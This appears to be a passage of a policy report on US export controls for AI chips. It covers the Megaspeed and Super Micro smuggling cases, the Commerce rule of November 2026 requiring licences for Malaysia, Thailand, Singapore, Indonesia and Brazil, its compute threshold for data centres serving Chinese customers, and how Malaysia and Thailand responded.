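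The Justice Department then took the lead. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report on how this happened. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel told the BIS agents by email that Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet the general counsel. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler had instructed the agents to handle the case by the book, but some officials thought the contact could taint the investigation. The Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. The two departments did not discuss the emails in their joint statement.

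Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025. They found that companies under investigation had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and they wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. In February 2026 the police concluded they had insufficient evidence of such an offence by Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role in the company, and barred her from returning. The Ministry of Home Affairs says inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

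In Malaysia, the trade ministry and customs are checking whether SpeedMatrix re-exported any chips. The ministry said it had never cleared either company, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the wider police inquiry into diversion is under the Strategic Trade Act and involves the central bank and the tax authority. On 18 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysia had yet to receive evidence of illegal re-exports by data-centre tenants and that "we cannot simply accuse".

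Five days later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, as AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports. The company now needs US approval to obtain American exports and will probably not get it. Blacklisting does not require a conviction, and the three governments have announced investigations of Megaspeed but no criminal charges.

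### The Super Micro indictment

In another large case, US prosecutors in March 2026 accused Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the company's general manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, whom they described as a "fixer". Fortune (2026) reported that the authorities had arrested Liaw and Sun and that Chang was a fugitive. Prosecutors did not accuse Super Micro itself of wrongdoing.

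The alleged scheme ran through a Southeast Asian company that the indictment calls "Company-1". Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. Super Micro shipped the servers, many assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors allege that about $510 million of servers went to China this way in three weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025.

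Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) describes the buyer, Company-1, only as an unnamed Southeast Asian company, so the case cannot serve as evidence about Malaysia or Thailand specifically. If Company-1 was in either country, the July draft would have required a licence before servers reached it. But the three weeks of shipments had ended more than a month before Bloomberg reported the draft.

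Between Trump's return to office and November 2026, US prosecutors charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the US Department of Justice. The department valued the chips involved at billions of dollars but did not say how many of the investigations involved Malaysia or Thailand.

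## The November 2026 rule and how it differs from the draft

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 16 November 2026 and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. The 132-page text calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a 2026 executive order requires. BIS again chose an interim final rule, so companies had no chance to comment before it took effect. An interim final rule stays in force until BIS changes it, although CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes this one as temporary.

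The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the National Security Council and the Treasury had directed the work and written the rule themselves. It did not explain why. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

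The rule runs to 132 pages, so officials are unlikely to have written it in the week before the announcement.

### The licence requirement for five countries

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips, servers containing them, or related software and technology to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia or Brazil. The requirement also covers re-exports to these countries and transfers within them. A Malaysian distributor that sells one of these servers from its own warehouse to another Malaysian company may therefore have to apply.

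The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies its choice of countries by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Elsewhere in the rule it refers to an "unacceptable" risk, which is a stronger claim, because a risk can be higher than normal and still be low.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so the list can grow if smugglers move elsewhere. BIS also threatens governments that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, among other penalties.

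The five-country requirement does not apply to shipments to American companies. A recipient qualifies if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The seller's nationality makes no difference. Amazon can import servers for its own data centre in Thailand without a licence, but an American server maker needs one to sell to a Thai operator. The exclusion comes with a reporting duty. Morrison Foerster says this duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, while Stan says the exempt companies file the reports monthly.

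In its summary of the rule, BIS does not say how it will review applications under the five-country requirement. It promises case-by-case review only for a separate control on data centres. A presumption of denial under the five-country requirement would leave local buyers dependent on American cloud companies.

### The control on data centres with Chinese customers

The other main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre in any country if the sender knows the site will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies from Macau or the D:5 group of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved.

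For Nvidia's H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The same threshold equals about 2,400 of the older A100s or about 330 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of roughly 36,000 each.

The threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese customers get, not to the size of the data centre. A site with 50,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without triggering the control. If data centres are networked to share work as a single unit, they count as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

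The rule narrows the loophole that let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely, although McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the rule as closing it. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, but it would have difficulty using them together to train one large model.

BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it does not think they pose the same national security threat. An operator that relies on this exemption will need to know what its customers are running, since the same chips can train a language model.

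Congress had been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, on the view that existing law did not provide it. The rule avoids that question by regulating the chips instead of the rental. The planned rental is the end use that triggers the licence requirement for the shipment. If a data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved.

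BIS's position is weaker for services that began before the rule. Their operators must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company planning to expand, but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs. Several of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access are also "contestable", according to Morrison Foerster. Wiley Rein says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's old position that remote computing is outside the EAR, but does not entirely overturn it.

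If an advanced chip's designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement, the rule also gives chip factories and packaging plants fewer ways to show that the chip is not a controlled data-centre chip.

### Comparison with the July 2025 draft

No known source shows that the rule was based on the July 2025 draft. Both single out Malaysia and Thailand and repeal the Diffusion Rule, but officials working on the same problem could have chosen those measures independently. BIS's statement about who wrote the rule is some evidence that it was written from scratch, though the Treasury and the National Security Council may have had access to the earlier text.

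| | July 2025 draft, as reported | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Malaysia and Thailand | Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, with a power to add more |
| Exemptions | A few months' grace for companies from the United States and friendly countries | A lasting exclusion for recipients with a US headquarters or parent, subject to reporting |
| Packaging | Exemptions to prevent supply-chain disruption | A licence exception for chip manufacturing stays, but packaging plants face stricter presumptions about some designers' chips |
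| Remote access | No provision reported | A licence for chips going to any data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau |
| Diffusion Rule | Formal repeal | Formal repeal of most of it |

BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule when it repealed the rest, according to Morrison Foerster. One is the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception in the table, which could help a Malaysian plant that packages chips but never uses them. The other is the worldwide reach of the rule that brings foreign-made chips under US jurisdiction. BIS removed the controls on AI model weights.

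Adding Singapore closes a gap that the fraud case there exposed. Under the new rule, but not the draft, Dell and Super Micro would have had to apply to BIS before shipping the servers to Singapore. A buyer willing to lie to Dell might also lie to BIS, but US officials have intelligence that a supplier lacks.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the position that American operators should run the chips that allies bought. The exclusion for American recipients also brings the rule closer to that position than the draft was.

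### An order of 1,000 chips in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has become the country's main location for data centres. Suppose that a data centre there orders 1,000 H100s, which have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. Whether the seller needs a licence depends on the date, the owner and the customers:

| Data centre | July 2025 | Reported draft | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
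| Malaysian owner, no Chinese customers | No licence in practice | Licence, possibly after a grace period | Licence |
| American owner, no Chinese customers | No licence in practice | Licence, possibly after a grace period | No licence, but the exporter must report |
| Malaysian owner, renting all 1,000 chips to a Chinese company | No licence in practice | Licence, possibly after a grace period | Licence under both the five-country requirement and the data-centre control |

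The American owner gains most from the new rule. But if it rented all 1,000 chips to the Chinese company, the seller would still need a licence, because the exclusion does not cover the data-centre control. If the Chinese company rented only 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP, that control would not apply. The American owner could then receive its order without a licence, while the Malaysian owner would still need one because of where it is.

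In each case the owner of the data centre buys the chips and the customer only rents them. Even in July 2025, a seller would have needed a licence to supply a data centre with a Chinese parent company. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to clear up confusion on this point. The promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule never suspended the 2023 requirement for subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, the guidance did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

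### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data-centre operators should comply with the rule. He was also asking US officials to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule treats data-centre services for third parties (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Johari would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects, some still under construction, once Washington officially communicated the requirements. The next day, a deputy minister promised to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

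When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities later that month, Malaysia told operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. The wider rule was harder to enforce, and Johari asked parliament on 1 December how "they expect us to enforce" it when Malaysia did not know who was importing the chips. He had asked Washington for a list of the importers, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Malaysia's own permit rule of July 2025 did not help because it covers only chips leaving the country. US licence applications and exporters' reports will provide some of this information for new orders, but not for the billions of dollars' worth of chips that arrived earlier.

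Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they produce in Malaysia only to the United States. He would not accept limits on companies from China or elsewhere that wanted to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as agreement to the US rule.

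BIS's summary of the rule contains neither condition. The five-country requirement covers chips going to Malaysia, whereas Anwar was talking about chips made there. An American company that packages chips in Malaysia can still send them to an ordinary buyer in Germany without a licence. Anwar may have been describing a demand from broader trade talks. He called the condition the point negotiations had reached, and said he had given Malaysia's position to President Trump, the Secretary of State and the US Trade Representative. His statement is therefore poor evidence that Malaysia has accepted the November rule.

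On 6 December Anwar called the restrictions "quite worrying", though under control for the moment, and said they could affect tens of thousands of workers. He had asked Johari and the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, to find out from chipmakers what the effects would be, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He was also seeking a common position within ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc.

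According to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, said in the article that investors had become "more selective" but had not fled, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

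That estimate comes from one anonymous person, who also said that operators reserve electricity well ahead of demand to lock in the price. Some of the lost capacity might therefore never have been built. The slowdown also began before the rule. On 13 November, three days before BIS announced the rule, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cited bankers who said that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled. Lenders were already worried about the smuggling investigations and possible new controls.

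### Thailand, Singapore and Nvidia

Thailand's government was reviewing the rule on 18 November and cited a chip import share of 0.7%, according to a headline in The Nation Thailand. The most detailed forecast for the country comes from an unnamed industry source in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). The source expected higher costs and delays, partly because operators would have to check who owns each customer and whether the customer passes computing power on to others. The source expected ordinary hosting without advanced chips to continue as before.

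The same source expected Amazon, Microsoft and Google to gain customers in Thailand. This follows fairly directly from the rule, since they can receive chips under the exclusion while Thai competitors wait for licences. The source also thought Chinese cloud providers in Thailand might switch to Chinese chips.

The licence requirement should affect fewer genuine local projects in Singapore than in Malaysia, because Nvidia physically delivers few of its products to Singapore. Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and Anwar have discussed a joint approach to the restrictions, according to Malaysiakini.

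Nvidia has made no known public statement on the rule. The exclusion protects its sales to American cloud companies in all five countries, but sales to local operators now depend on BIS.

### The choice of countries and enforcement

There is little published criticism of the country list. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the little-known website Bureaucracy Times, questions how officials chose the countries and whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule.

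The public evidence is stronger for some of the five countries than for others. Investigators have traced suspect servers through Singapore to Malaysia. The case for including Thailand is stronger than it was in July 2025, because the entities blacklisted with Megaspeed include at least one there. Brazil's inclusion is the hardest to explain, because none of the main smuggling cases made public so far is known to have run through it.

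On enforcement, Johari's complaint carries more weight than the website's because he is describing his own government's records. BIS staff in Washington can refuse a licence, but they will often need help from the operator or Malaysian officials to learn whether a Johor data centre has taken on a Chinese customer. The rule leaves much of this work to the companies, which must check their customers for direct and indirect Chinese ownership.

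### Deadlines in early 2027

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and the method for adding up linked data centres to be key issues for companies that respond.

The 90-day period applies only to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies, and it ends on 17 February 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as time for companies with pending chip sales to get licences, but a seller with an unfilled order from a Malaysian company has needed a licence since 19 November. The only relief for shipments is a 30-day allowance for certain goods already on their way.
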